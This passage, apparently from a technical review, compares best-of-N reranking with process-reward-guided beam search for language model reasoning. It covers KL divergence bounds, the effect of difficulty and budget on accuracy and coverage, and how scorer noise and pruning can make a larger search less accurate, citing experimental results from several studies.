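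A trained policy can move much further from the base policy than selection among a few samples allows. To limit this, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward and look for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation. At the optimum, a small change in the probability of any output must leave the objective unchanged, which means that $\log\pi(y)$ equals $\log\pi_0(y)+r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant. Hence

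$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy multiplies each of the base policy's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Suppose half of the base policy's solutions to Mia's problem end in 8 dollars with a reward of 1, and half end in 3 dollars with a reward of 0. With β = 0.5, the factor for the correct half is $e^2$, or 7.4, which raises its share to 88 per cent. With β = 0.25, its share is 98 per cent. Best-of-3 and best-of-6, respectively, would reach almost the same shares.

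By construction, no policy earns a higher average reward than the ideal policy at the same distance from the base policy, but best-of-N can come close. Beirami and colleagues give an example with three possible outputs in which best-of-N and the ideal policy are different distributions but have nearly the same trade-off between KL divergence and how often their output beats the base policy's. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves a more general result for text in which each token depends on a limited stretch of what came before and the reward adds up over neighbouring tokens. If N grows exponentially with the length of the text, the divergence per token between best-of-N and the ideal policy shrinks to zero. For single-token outputs, the two are identical only when the rewards follow one particular exponential distribution.

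Training doesn't reach this ideal in practice. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Their reward model, trained on human comparisons, scored whole summaries, and they optimized against it with both best-of-N and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. At the same average reward, people judged the summaries from both methods to be similar in quality, but the PPO policy was further from the starting policy. Mudgal and colleagues also found that best-of-N achieved higher reward than PPO at the same KL divergence when the reward was response length. Since the ideal policy does at least as well as best-of-N at every distance, the gap must arise because PPO doesn't reach that policy.

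The distances that Stiennon and colleagues report overlap with those possible for search. For best-of-8 to best-of-512, the formula gives upper bounds of 1.2 to 5.2 nats. Most of the PPO policies ranged from 1.8 to 19 nats, depending mainly on the penalty, and one that was optimized much harder reached about 250. Best-of-N would need about 500 million samples for its bound to reach 19 nats, and about $10^{109}$ for 250. A search with 16 candidates at each of ten steps has a bound of 18.4 nats, close to the upper end of the main PPO range. Search therefore lies between reranking and training only in a loose sense, since a long and strict search may move the output further than lightly penalized training does. The tasks also differ, since the summaries were at most 48 tokens long and the ten-step figures are for an idealized mathematics problem.

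Developers can also run a search on a trained policy. Mudgal and colleagues applied blockwise selection to a policy trained on comparisons between pairs of responses. When the output had moved about 5 nats from the base model, half from training and half from selection, this combination did about as well with 8 candidates per block as selection on the base policy did with 32.

### Equal distances, different changes

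KL divergence counts every change in the output, whether or not it affects correctness. If the base policy begins one solution in a thousand with "Okay", a policy that always begins that way has moved 6.9 nats. That is further than the 6.4-nat bound for the ten-step search, yet it solves no more problems. The perfect judge in the ten-step example raised accuracy from 11 to 98 per cent while moving the output only 2.1 nats.

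Because KL divergence is an average, two methods with the same KL bound can also differ in how much they favour rare solutions. Best-of-1,575 can make a solution at most 1,575 times as likely as it is under the base policy. The ten-step search with four candidates per step has the same KL bound, but it can make a particular solution up to $4^{10}$, or about a million, times as likely. If a verifier badly overrates a solution that the base policy writes once in a million attempts, best-of-1,575 will return it at most 0.16 per cent of the time. The ten-step search may return it much more often, provided the scores favour it at every step.

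Search still depends on steps that the base policy can sample. If the one useful next step has a probability of 1 in 10,000, four candidates will include it about once in 2,500 attempts, however good the PRM is. Search can recombine sampled steps, but it can't make a rare step more likely to be sampled. Training can raise that step's probability with each update, provided the policy samples it occasionally and the reward favours it. The ideal policy also gives zero probability to anything the base policy could never write, but many updates can make an extremely rare output common.

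Training updates build on one another. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, and they consider it an inadequate measure of how much optimization has taken place. In search, every new candidate step still comes from the unchanged base policy, but it may continue a prefix that the policy would rarely have written.

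Search also leaves the policy unchanged from one question to the next. If the PRM overrates a bad step in Mia's problem, the system may return a wrong answer, but the next question is still answered with the same policy. If training rewards the same mistake, it changes the weights, which can affect every later question, including kinds of question absent from the training data. A KL divergence measured on mathematics problems does not show how far the policy has moved on other kinds of question.

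## Accuracy at small and large search budgets

KL divergence measures how far a search moves the policy's output, but not whether the new output is more accurate. In an experiment published in August 2024, Snell and colleagues found that beam search was more accurate than best-of-N reranking at small budgets but lost its lead at large ones. Later work has found the same pattern with other models. It has also found that with some scorers search usually stays ahead at large budgets, and that on some tasks it is behind even at small ones.

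### Six methods on 500 questions

The policy was PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, with four worked examples in its prompt. The test set was 500 questions from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. The PRM was trained on Monte Carlo labels from the same policy. When used to rerank samples in best-of-N tests, it beat an ORM built on the same base model, and its advantage grew with the number of samples.

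Snell and colleagues tested budgets of up to 256 complete answers. They ran weighted best-of-N and two beam searches, one with M fixed at 4 and one with M equal to the square root of N. They also ran both beam searches with a three-step lookahead and the square-root version with a one-step lookahead. All six methods used the same PRM and the same weighted vote at the end, so differences in accuracy come from using the PRM during generation as well as afterwards.

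Snell and colleagues found that beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets it was often less accurate. They plot the accuracy curves but don't state the budget at which they cross, so the crossover can be located from their text only between the smallest budgets and 256.

Lookahead generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. This may be because it had fewer candidates, but Snell and colleagues also suggest that a stronger search is better at finding solutions that the PRM overrates. Their equal-budget comparison can't separate the two effects.

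The evidence that search exploited the PRM comes mainly from examples. In some, the search added repetitive steps with little content to the end of a solution, and in others it returned solutions of only one or two steps. These are plausible signs of over-optimization, but Snell and colleagues inferred the cause from them and did not test it separately.

### Easy, medium and hard questions

The average over 500 questions hides large differences between them. To measure difficulty, Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 solutions per question from the policy and calculated the share that were correct. They sorted the questions by this pass rate into five groups of about 100. These groups predicted the benefit of extra computation better than the difficulty levels people had assigned to the MATH problems.

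They then compared best-of-N with the M = 4 beam search at budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256:

| Questions, by the policy's pass rate | Result as the budget grows |
|---|---|
| Easiest two groups | Beam search loses accuracy, best-of-N does not |
| Third and fourth groups | Beam search is consistently more accurate than best-of-N |
| Hardest group | No method makes much progress |

At high budgets, the two methods had similar accuracy over all 500 questions because beam search's losses on easy questions offset its gains on harder ones. Beam search would have looked worse on a test set with more easy questions and better on one with more questions from the third and fourth groups. The budget at which it loses its lead therefore depends partly on the mix of questions.

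The policy seems to limit accuracy on the hardest group of questions. Snell and colleagues also compared search using a small model against a model with about 14 times as many parameters, at equal total computation for training and use. Search with the small model was often the better use of computation on easy and intermediate questions, but the larger model usually was on the hardest ones.

### Choosing the method by difficulty

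If beam search helps on some questions and hurts on others, a system could choose the method for each question. Snell and colleagues tested this with two-fold cross-validation. Within each difficulty group, they found the best method on half of the questions and measured its accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves.

With this choice, 16 generations per question came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. This fourfold saving is the largest reported.

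The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to measure difficulty. The pass rate requires known answers, which a deployed system doesn't have, so Snell and colleagues also tried predicting difficulty from the PRM's average score. This gave similar results, although some of the benefit disappeared at higher budgets. But the prediction still requires 2,048 solutions per question, 128 times the 16 generations the method then uses. The method saves compute overall only if an estimate that takes far less compute works about as well. Snell and colleagues suggest training a model to predict difficulty from the question alone, but they did not try it.

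### Coverage with 1 to 32 finished paths

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared the coverage of beam search and plain repeated sampling. Coverage ignores whether a scorer could pick out the correct solution. They tested Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as policies on MATH and on GSM8K, an easier benchmark of school word problems, and averaged each result over three runs.

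They also tried two kinds of scorer, a PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd labels of Wang and colleagues and an *outcome-supervised value model* (OVM). The OVM learns only from whether final answers are correct, but it scores every prefix by its estimated chance of success. The PRM may have been at a disadvantage, because Yu, Li and Wang found noise and missing labels in its training data.

With one finished path, search was well ahead of repeated sampling, and PRM-guided search led by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K. By 16 paths it had fallen behind on that dataset, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook OVM-guided search at 4 paths. At 32 paths, it led OVM-guided search by about 20 points and PRM-guided search by nearly 30.

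The results show large differences by difficulty. The next table gives search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH. The difficulty levels are the benchmark's own, and Level 1 is the easiest.

| Scorer and number of finished paths | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVM, 1 path | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
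| OVM, 32 paths | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM, 1 path | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM, 32 paths | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

With one path, search helps most in the middle of the range. With 32 paths, the OVM's losses increase at every level, while the PRM's flatten from level 3 on.

The losses grew on problem levels left out of the training data. When Yu, Li and Wang left out level 4, the OVM's loss on that level at 32 paths rose from 19.3 to 25.8 points. Leaving out level 5 raised its loss on level 5 from 23.9 to 32.8 points. The PRM's losses were already large and rose by only 1 to 2 points.

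They also kept 8 survivors but had the scorer select them from more candidates. The extra candidates did not help and in some settings reduced coverage.

### How much text each path costs

Yu, Li and Wang compare the two methods at equal numbers of finished solutions, but search generates far more text for each one. At every step, the search considers 8 candidates per surviving path, so M = 8 and N is eight times the number of paths. A search that returns one solution generates about as much text as sampling 8 independent solutions, and a search that returns 32 generates about as much as sampling 256.

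This makes the early lead look larger than it would be if both methods generated the same amount of text. If the policy solves a question 10 per cent of the time, 8 samples have a 57 per cent chance of including a correct solution. A fair baseline for the one-path search would be best-of-8 with the same scorer, since both would end with a single answer. Part of the 20-point lead on GSM8K could come from the additional text.

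At large budgets, however, accounting for the amount of text makes search's losses more striking. At 32 paths, search used roughly eight times as much text as repeated sampling but still found a correct solution for fewer questions. With the same amount of text, repeated sampling would have produced 256 solutions per question and found a correct one for even more questions.

### How often the scorer discarded every good prefix

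To find out where the searches failed, Yu, Li and Wang examined OVM-guided runs with 64 candidates and 8 survivors per step. They called a prefix valid if at least one of its sampled continuations (4 on GSM8K, 16 on MATH) reached the correct answer. They classed a failure as a generation failure if, at some step, the policy produced no valid prefix, and as a selection failure if the policy produced valid prefixes but the scorer kept none.

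Selection accounted for 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, depending on the policy and the problems, so the scorer seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the policy. In a separate test of the first step alone, more questions had a valid candidate as the number of candidates rose to 256, but the number for which the OVM and the PRM kept a valid one rose little and sometimes fell. Keeping more candidates narrowed the gap, but it remained large even when 16 were kept.

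The percentages probably overstate how many failures the scorer causes. Suppose all 64 candidates have only a 1 per cent chance of leading to a correct answer. With 16 continuations from each, at least one will almost certainly succeed, and its candidate will count as valid. If the scorer drops that candidate, the problem is counted as a selection failure, although keeping the candidate would seldom have solved it. The figures also apply only to the OVM. Yu, Li and Wang expected generation failures to be similar with the PRM but did not publish the same breakdown for it.

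### Why the experiments disagree about hard problems

Snell and colleagues found that search lost accuracy on easy questions, while Yu, Li and Wang found the largest losses on hard ones. The two results are compatible, mainly because the same search affects accuracy and coverage differently.

Suppose a policy solves a hard question 5 per cent of the time. If it samples 32 independent solutions, there is an 81 per cent chance that at least one is correct. But on average only 1.6 are correct, and a reranker has to pick one of those from among about 30 wrong ones. If the reranker succeeds on 30 per cent of such questions, repeated sampling has 81 per cent coverage and 30 per cent accuracy.

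Now suppose that search ends with 32 closely related solutions, nearly all correct on half of these questions and all wrong on the other half. Its coverage and accuracy are then both about 50 per cent, so it has 31 points less coverage than repeated sampling but 20 points more accuracy. This invented example shows how one search could fit both sets of results.

On easy questions, by contrast, a weighted vote over independent solutions will rarely fail. If the policy is right 80 per cent of the time, about 26 of 32 solutions are correct. Search can lower accuracy here by favouring one bad line of reasoning until wrong answers outweigh right ones, but coverage falls only if no correct solution survives. Coverage can therefore fail to reflect much of the harm on easy questions, just as much of the variety lost on hard ones may not show up in accuracy.

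The two experiments also define "hard" differently. Yu, Li and Wang used MATH's human-assigned difficulty levels, while Snell and colleagues used their policy's pass rate. On level 5, repeated sampling beat PRM-guided search by 37.8 points at 32 paths, so DeepSeekMath must have solved at least 37.8 per cent of those problems with repeated sampling. On the hardest group of problems in Snell and colleagues' experiment, no method made much progress, so none could beat another by much.

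The searches also differed. The beam search in Snell and colleagues' difficulty comparison kept a quarter of the candidates at each step, while Yu, Li and Wang kept an eighth. Snell and colleagues trained their PRM on their own policy's solutions, while the Math-Shepherd labels came from another model's solutions. None of these experiments measured both accuracy and coverage for the same searches at matched generation budgets, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

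A system that returns one answer to a mathematics question should be judged by its accuracy. Yu, Li and Wang point out that coverage is the right measure where a program can check every finished solution, as in formal theorem proving or code generation with reliable tests. For those applications, their results strongly support independent sampling at large budgets.

### Seven reward models and many policies

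Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested whether the pattern depends on the models. They combined Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters with seven public PRMs. Most of their budgets were 4, 16, 64 and 256, with M = 4. They used the same 500 MATH questions and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition with 30 problems.

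Besides best-of-N and ordinary beam search, they ran *diverse verifier tree search*. This method divides the budget into N/M separate searches, so the survivors can't all descend from one parent. They left out lookahead and Monte Carlo tree search, citing the poor efficiency that Snell and colleagues had found.

The best method often depended on the PRM. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, search guided by the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved considerably as the budget grew, and it was usually the best method with those PRMs. Search guided by the Math-Shepherd PRM or either of two RLHFlow PRMs did poorly, sometimes worse than a majority vote without any scorer, and best-of-N was usually the best method with those three. Search performance therefore does not always decline by the time the budget reaches 256 candidates.

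Liu and colleagues attribute the weak results to PRMs scoring text unlike their training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Qwen PRMs were also trained on other models' solutions and still worked well with Llama. The PRM's label quality and base model may matter as much, and Liu and colleagues mention the base model as a possible factor. PRMs that were better at finding errors also gave better results at test time, with diminishing returns.

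One example shows how the choice of PRM can change both the answer and the number of tokens used. The question asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that contains only the digits 0 and 2. With one RLHFlow PRM as the guide, the policy used 890 tokens and answered 660, which is wrong because it contains the digit 6. With the other, it worked through several candidates and found the correct answer, 2220, after 2,419 tokens. Each PRM gave a score of 0.81 to the final line of the response it guided.

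The difference in length is typical of these two PRMs. With the same policy and nominal budget, searches with one PRM used nearly twice as many tokens as searches with the other. The PRM with the longer searches was also trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens instead of 237. Most of these experiments measure budget by the number of candidates, so two searches with the same budget can differ almost twofold in computation.

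### Larger policies gain less from search

Liu and colleagues found that search did better than best-of-N with small Qwen policies and worse with large ones. They suggest that a stronger policy makes fewer mistakes at each step and needs less guidance.

Question difficulty explains part of this. Qwen2.5 72B solved 76 per cent of the MATH questions in more than 80 per cent of its attempts, so sorting the questions into five equal groups would put many easy ones in the harder groups. Liu and colleagues therefore used fixed pass-rate thresholds. They called a question easy if the policy solved it in at least 50 per cent of attempts, medium if it did so in 10 to 50 per cent, and hard if it did so in fewer than 10 per cent.

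| Policy size | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 7 billion parameters | Best-of-N | Beam search | Beam search |
| 7 to 32 billion | Diverse tree search | Diverse tree search | Beam search |
| 72 billion | Best-of-N | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

For small policies, this agrees with Snell and colleagues' results on easy and medium questions. The 72-billion-parameter policy is an exception, because best-of-N worked better even on questions that were hard for that policy.

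The gains from any extra computation also shrank as policies improved. On MATH, Llama 3.2 1B solved 26.0 per cent of questions with one answer each, 39.0 per cent with a majority vote, and 66.2 per cent with the method Liu and colleagues judged best for it. For Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 83.8, 87.2 and 91.8 per cent. These results mix search and reranking, so they measure the value of a good scorer with a suitable method, not of search alone.

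Search can improve accuracy more on harder problems. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 rose from 92.4 to 95.2 per cent on MATH, but from 63.3 to 83.3 per cent on the harder AIME (from 19 problems to 25).

Liu and colleagues tested one policy, Llama 3.2 1B, at a budget above 256. At 512, it reached 72.2 per cent on MATH, 6 points above its main result. Its AIME score fell from 16.7 to 10.0 per cent, but this is a drop from five problems to three, too small to show a decline. On AIME in general, coverage rose a lot with the budget, while the accuracy of the selected answers rose only moderately. Additional samples often contained the right answer, but the scorer didn't reliably select it.

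### Beam search with language model judges

Most of this work concerns problems with a single correct answer. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested beam search on open-ended questions in medicine and science, using a general language model as a judge instead of a trained PRM. The judge received the question, the partial response and a rubric (a list of what a good answer should contain), and rated the partial response from 0 to 100 for its potential to become a good response. A larger model graded the final responses.

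The experiments tested three sizes of search, each with M = 4. The smallest scored 4 candidates per step and kept 1, the next scored 8 and kept 2, and the largest scored 20 and kept 5. The scores below are percentages of the rubric points, and a "direct" response is a single response generated without search.

| Policy and field | Judge | Direct | 4 candidates | 8 candidates | 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
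| Qwen2.5 1.5B, science | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.5 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, science | Qwen3 30B | 36.5 | 41.5 | 44.7 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | GPT-OSS 20B | 55.1 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, science | Qwen3 30B | 55.1 | 45.7 | 49.1 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, medicine | GPT-OSS 20B | 26.4 | 30.7 | 36.4 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, medicine | Qwen3 30B | 26.4 | 38.1 | 46.4 | 52.3 |
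| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | GPT-OSS 20B | 52.2 | 46.4 | 55.6 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | Qwen3 30B | 52.2 | 53.0 | 61.9 | 66.0 |

In every row, the score rises with the size of the search. But on science questions, Llama scored lower with search than without it at all three search sizes. With 4 candidates and GPT-OSS as the judge, its score dropped by 14.6 points.

This differs from the pattern on mathematics, where search does best at small budgets. Averaged over the eight rows, search scored 0.9 points below the direct response with 4 candidates, 4.9 above it with 8 and 10.5 above it with 20. In Zhang, Li and colleagues' separate test of best-of-N with the same two judges, the average gain was 7.8 points with 4 responses and 17.2 with 40, and every setting improved on the direct response. The comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that search beat best-of-N at small budgets.

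The judge in these searches had the question's rubric, whereas the PRMs in the mathematics experiments did not have the correct answer. A judge without the rubric might guide the search less well. The number of survivors also grew from 1 to 5 as the number of candidates increased, so some of the improvement may come from keeping more candidates rather than generating more.

### Choosing among attempts at agent tasks

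Selection also improves results on agent tasks, which require a series of actions such as running commands or editing files. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare complete attempts. On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1 per cent of single attempts, and choosing among five attempts per task raised this to 86.5 per cent. Coverage, the share of tasks on which at least one of the five attempts succeeded, was 92.1 per cent, so selection achieved 3.4 of the 9 points available.

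Kwok and colleagues' gain on Terminal-Bench comes from choosing among whole attempts, which is reranking rather than search. They have also built a tool that generates several responses to each request from a coding agent and passes on the best one. That would be step-level search that keeps only one candidate at each step.

They also tested repeated scoring as a way to use a larger budget, running the verifier on the same pairs of attempts up to 16 times and averaging its scores. The share of pairs in which the successful attempt scored higher rose from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent, with smaller gains from the later repeats. The mathematics experiments mostly added candidates and kept the scoring compute per candidate fixed, so they don't show how repeated scoring would affect search.

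### The range of budgets tested

| Work | Scorer | Policy | Measure | Budget | Where search loses its lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PRM with labels from the same policy | PaLM 2-S* | Accuracy | Up to 256 complete answers | At large budgets overall, but not on the third and fourth difficulty groups |
| Yu, Li and Wang | PRM trained on Math-Shepherd | Mistral 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B | Coverage | 1 to 32 paths, each with 8 candidates per step | By 16 paths on GSM8K |
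| Yu, Li and Wang | OVM | Mistral 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B | Coverage | 1 to 32 paths, each with 8 candidates per step | At 4 paths on MATH |
| Liu and colleagues | Seven public PRMs | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 72B | Accuracy | 4 to 256, and 512 for one policy | Depends on the PRM, the policy and the difficulty |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Two language model judges with rubrics | Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.1 8B | Rubric score | 4 to 20 candidates per step | No early lead over best-of-N, scores still rising at 20 |

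The judge-guided searches all used smaller budgets than those at which search lost its lead in mathematics. The smallest such budget, with the OVM on MATH, was 4 finished paths, or 32 candidates per step, while the largest judge-guided search used 20 candidates per step. The steady gains of the judge-guided searches therefore don't show that judges avoid the decline. A run with 64 or 256 candidates per step would test this directly.

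The mathematics searches use at most 256 candidates per step, except that Liu and colleagues gave one small policy a budget of 512. Snell and colleagues drew 2,048 solutions per question, but only to measure difficulty. None of these experiments ran a step-level search with thousands of candidates, so they don't show whether the searches that were still improving at 256 would keep improving, level off or decline.

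## Why more search can lower accuracy

If scores were always right, a larger search could not do worse than a smaller one, because the system could ignore any extra candidates that were no better. Real scores contain two kinds of error. *Random error* varies unpredictably between candidates. In Mia's problem, a prefix with 6 × 5 = 35 might score 0.08 in one wording and 0.30 in another. *Systematic error* recurs with a particular feature of the text, so a PRM that overrates very short solutions will do so across many questions. Irreversible pruning can make either kind more harmful, because a search that drops a good prefix after one bad score never finishes it.

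These causes need different remedies. Averaging several scorers reduces random error but not an error they all share. Keeping more prefixes protects a search against occasional scoring errors, but the search will still favour prefixes that the PRM consistently scores too high.

### The best of many wrong candidates

The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for one round of selection among N candidates. It assumes that exactly one candidate is correct, that this candidate is better than the others by a fixed amount Δ, and that every score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

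The noise in any one wrong candidate's score averages zero. But the highest-scoring of the N − 1 wrong candidates has probably had some luck, and on average its noise is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\log(N-1)}$$

The correct candidate gets no such bonus, because there is only one of it. Once the bonus exceeds Δ, the best wrong candidate has the higher expected score. Setting the two equal gives what Dalal and colleagues call the maximum useful pool:

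$$N_{\max}=1+\exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The square-root expression overstates the bonus in small pools. For the best of eight wrong candidates, it gives 2.04σ, but the true average is 1.42σ, so the last column below uses the true average.

| Δ/σ | Maximum useful pool by the formula | With the true average bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 28 |
| 3 | 91 | about 440 |

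In both columns, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search. Raising Δ/σ from 2 to 3 increases the limit more than tenfold, so Dalal and colleagues advise developers to improve the scorer before widening the beam.

The limit marks the point where the correct candidate and the best wrong one have equal expected scores. Selection can still beat chance beyond it. In a pool of 16 with Δ = σ, which is far beyond the limit, a random pick is correct 6 per cent of the time, while the highest-scoring candidate is correct 26 per cent of the time. A beam that keeps the top four retains the correct candidate 61 per cent of the time. Dalal and colleagues describe the limit as conservative, because beam search keeps several prefixes and a real pool often contains more than one correct candidate.

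### The test on MR-BEN

Dalal and colleagues ran beam search with policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects ranging from mathematics to medicine. Some searches scored candidates with the Math-Shepherd PRM. Others used *perplexity*, which measures how predictable a solution is to the policy that wrote it, and favoured the most predictable solutions. A search of width 4 kept four prefixes and generated four continuations of each, so N was 16 and M was 4. At width 1, the policy wrote one solution without any selection.

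| Scorer | Policy | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| PRM | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| PRM | Mistral 7B | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |
| Perplexity | Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Perplexity | Mistral 7B | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |

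With the PRM, accuracy was 3.4 to 8.9 percentage points higher at width 4 than at width 1. With perplexity, it barely changed for Qwen and fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral. The effect of a wider beam therefore depended heavily on the scorer. But no PRM-guided search peaked below width 4, and Mistral's dip at width 3 was smaller than the standard error, so the experiment did not reach the decline that the theory predicts for PRMs. Wider beams would have taken too much compute, because each repetition of a single subject at width 4 took about a week on one GPU.

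The test of the formula is also weak. Without measuring Δ or σ, Dalal and colleagues inferred a low ratio for perplexity and a ratio of at least 2.33 for the PRM from the same accuracy figures that the formula is supposed to explain. They also compared search only with a single solution, although a search of width 4 generates about as much text as 16 solutions. A majority vote or best-of-16 might have raised accuracy as much.

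In one failure of the perplexity search with Mistral on high-school biology, a candidate leading to the wrong answer beat a candidate leading to the right one by 0.009. The gap between the top two candidates was below 0.1 in 44 per cent of 2,770 selections, which suggests that many choices were close to arbitrary. A small gap does no harm, though, when both candidates are correct or both are wrong.

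In 25 cases where the single solution was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the wrong solution had the better score. Dalal and colleagues interpret this as the overestimation their theory predicts. But a search that selects for high scores will usually end with a higher score than an unselected solution, whether its answer is right or wrong. The pattern would also appear if perplexity systematically favoured bland, predictable text.

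### When extra candidates include correct ones

Assuming a single correct candidate implies that every candidate added to the pool is wrong. But when a system draws more samples from an unchanged policy, each new sample is as likely to be correct as the earlier ones. The number of correct candidates then grows with the pool, and the highest-scoring correct candidate also benefits from random scoring error.

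Dalal and colleagues don't work through that case, so the derivation here is our own. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is correct, and keep their assumption of equal, normally distributed noise. If $m$ is the score halfway between the average correct and average wrong candidate, the odds that a candidate with score $y$ is correct are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\left(\frac{\Delta\,(y-m)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

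The odds rise with $y$ without limit. Adding candidates can only raise the top score in the pool, so the top-scoring candidate's accuracy approaches 100 per cent for any positive $p$ and Δ, however small. The next table compares the two assumptions for Δ = σ.

| Candidates | Top score is correct, exactly one correct candidate | Top score is correct, each candidate has a 25 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
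| 4 | 55% | 45% |
| 16 | 26% | 64% |
| 64 | 11% | 77% |
| 256 | 4% | 85% |

Both columns use the same scorer and differ only in the supply of correct candidates, which is enough to change a steep decline in accuracy into a steady rise.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a more general result for independent candidates and any distribution of scores. As N grows, the accuracy of the top-scoring candidate approaches the share of correct candidates at the very top of the score range. With equal normal noise, that share is 100 per cent. With a real PRM, whose scores may bunch just below 1, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

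Random error can lower accuracy as the pool grows, but only under further conditions. One is that correct candidates make up a smaller share of the larger pool. This can happen if the extra prefixes kept by a wider beam are worse and have fewer good continuations. Another is noise with heavier tails than the normal distribution. If very large errors are common enough, an extreme score is weak evidence of quality, and accuracy rises at first but then falls back towards $p$, the accuracy of a single sample. It can fall below $p$ if the scores of wrong candidates are noisier than those of correct ones, since the highest scores will then belong mostly to wrong candidates. The remaining possibility is systematic error, which gives particular wrong solutions the highest scores.

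Choosing at random among all the candidates that pass a yes-or-no check avoids the problem of extremes. If $a$ is the chance that a sample is correct and passes, and $s$ is the chance that it passes at all, Iyengar shows that accuracy on a question is

$$\frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

When a pass/fail check is used to choose among N sampled solutions, accuracy never falls as N grows. Suppose the policy is right 10 per cent of the time, and the check passes 90 per cent of correct solutions and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Accuracy is then 24 per cent with four samples and levels off at 33 per cent with more. An imperfect check therefore limits the gain from more sampling but does not by itself cause a decline. Accuracy falls only when another factor is present, such as always choosing the highest-scoring solution when the highest scores are less reliable than slightly lower ones.

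### Errors that pruning makes permanent

The calculations so far cover one round of selection, but a search selects prefixes after every step. In the ten-step example, a 10 per cent chance of losing every good prefix at each step was enough to cancel the search's advantage over best-of-4. Keeping several prefixes reduces that risk only if the scorer doesn't make the same error on all of them.

Suppose four good prefixes are available at each step, and the scorer has a 30 per cent chance of underrating each one so badly that the search drops it. If these errors are independent, the search loses all four only 0.8 per cent of the time, and it still has a good prefix after ten steps 92 per cent of the time. If the scorer always underrates either all four or none, the chance of still having a good prefix after ten steps is under 3 per cent. The ten-step figures assume a new chance of error at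 every step. A scorer that consistently underrates one early passage does less damage, because the search either loses the good prefixes at once or keeps them throughout.

Candidates in a beam are likely to share scoring errors because many of them share most of their text. In Mia's problem, prefixes A1 and A2 both begin with A, so if the PRM overrates something in A, both get inflated scores. Dalal and colleagues treat the noise terms as independent because the policy samples each candidate separately and the scorer evaluates each one separately. But the scorer will still tend to make the same mistake whenever it evaluates the same opening lines.

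Survivors also become more closely related as a search goes on, even if the scores are meaningless. Take N = 16 and M = 4, and let the system pick its four survivors at random. Any two survivors have a 3 in 15 chance of being siblings, since three of the other 15 candidates have the same parent. The chance that two survivors of the tenth round still descend from different first steps is

$$\left(1-\frac{3}{15}\right)^9\approx 0.13$$

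At N = 256, the chance is 90 per cent with M = 4 and 58 per cent with M = 16, the two settings that Snell and colleagues used. Real scores speed up the loss of variety when siblings get similar scores. A final vote among closely related solutions then counts nearly the same solution several times.

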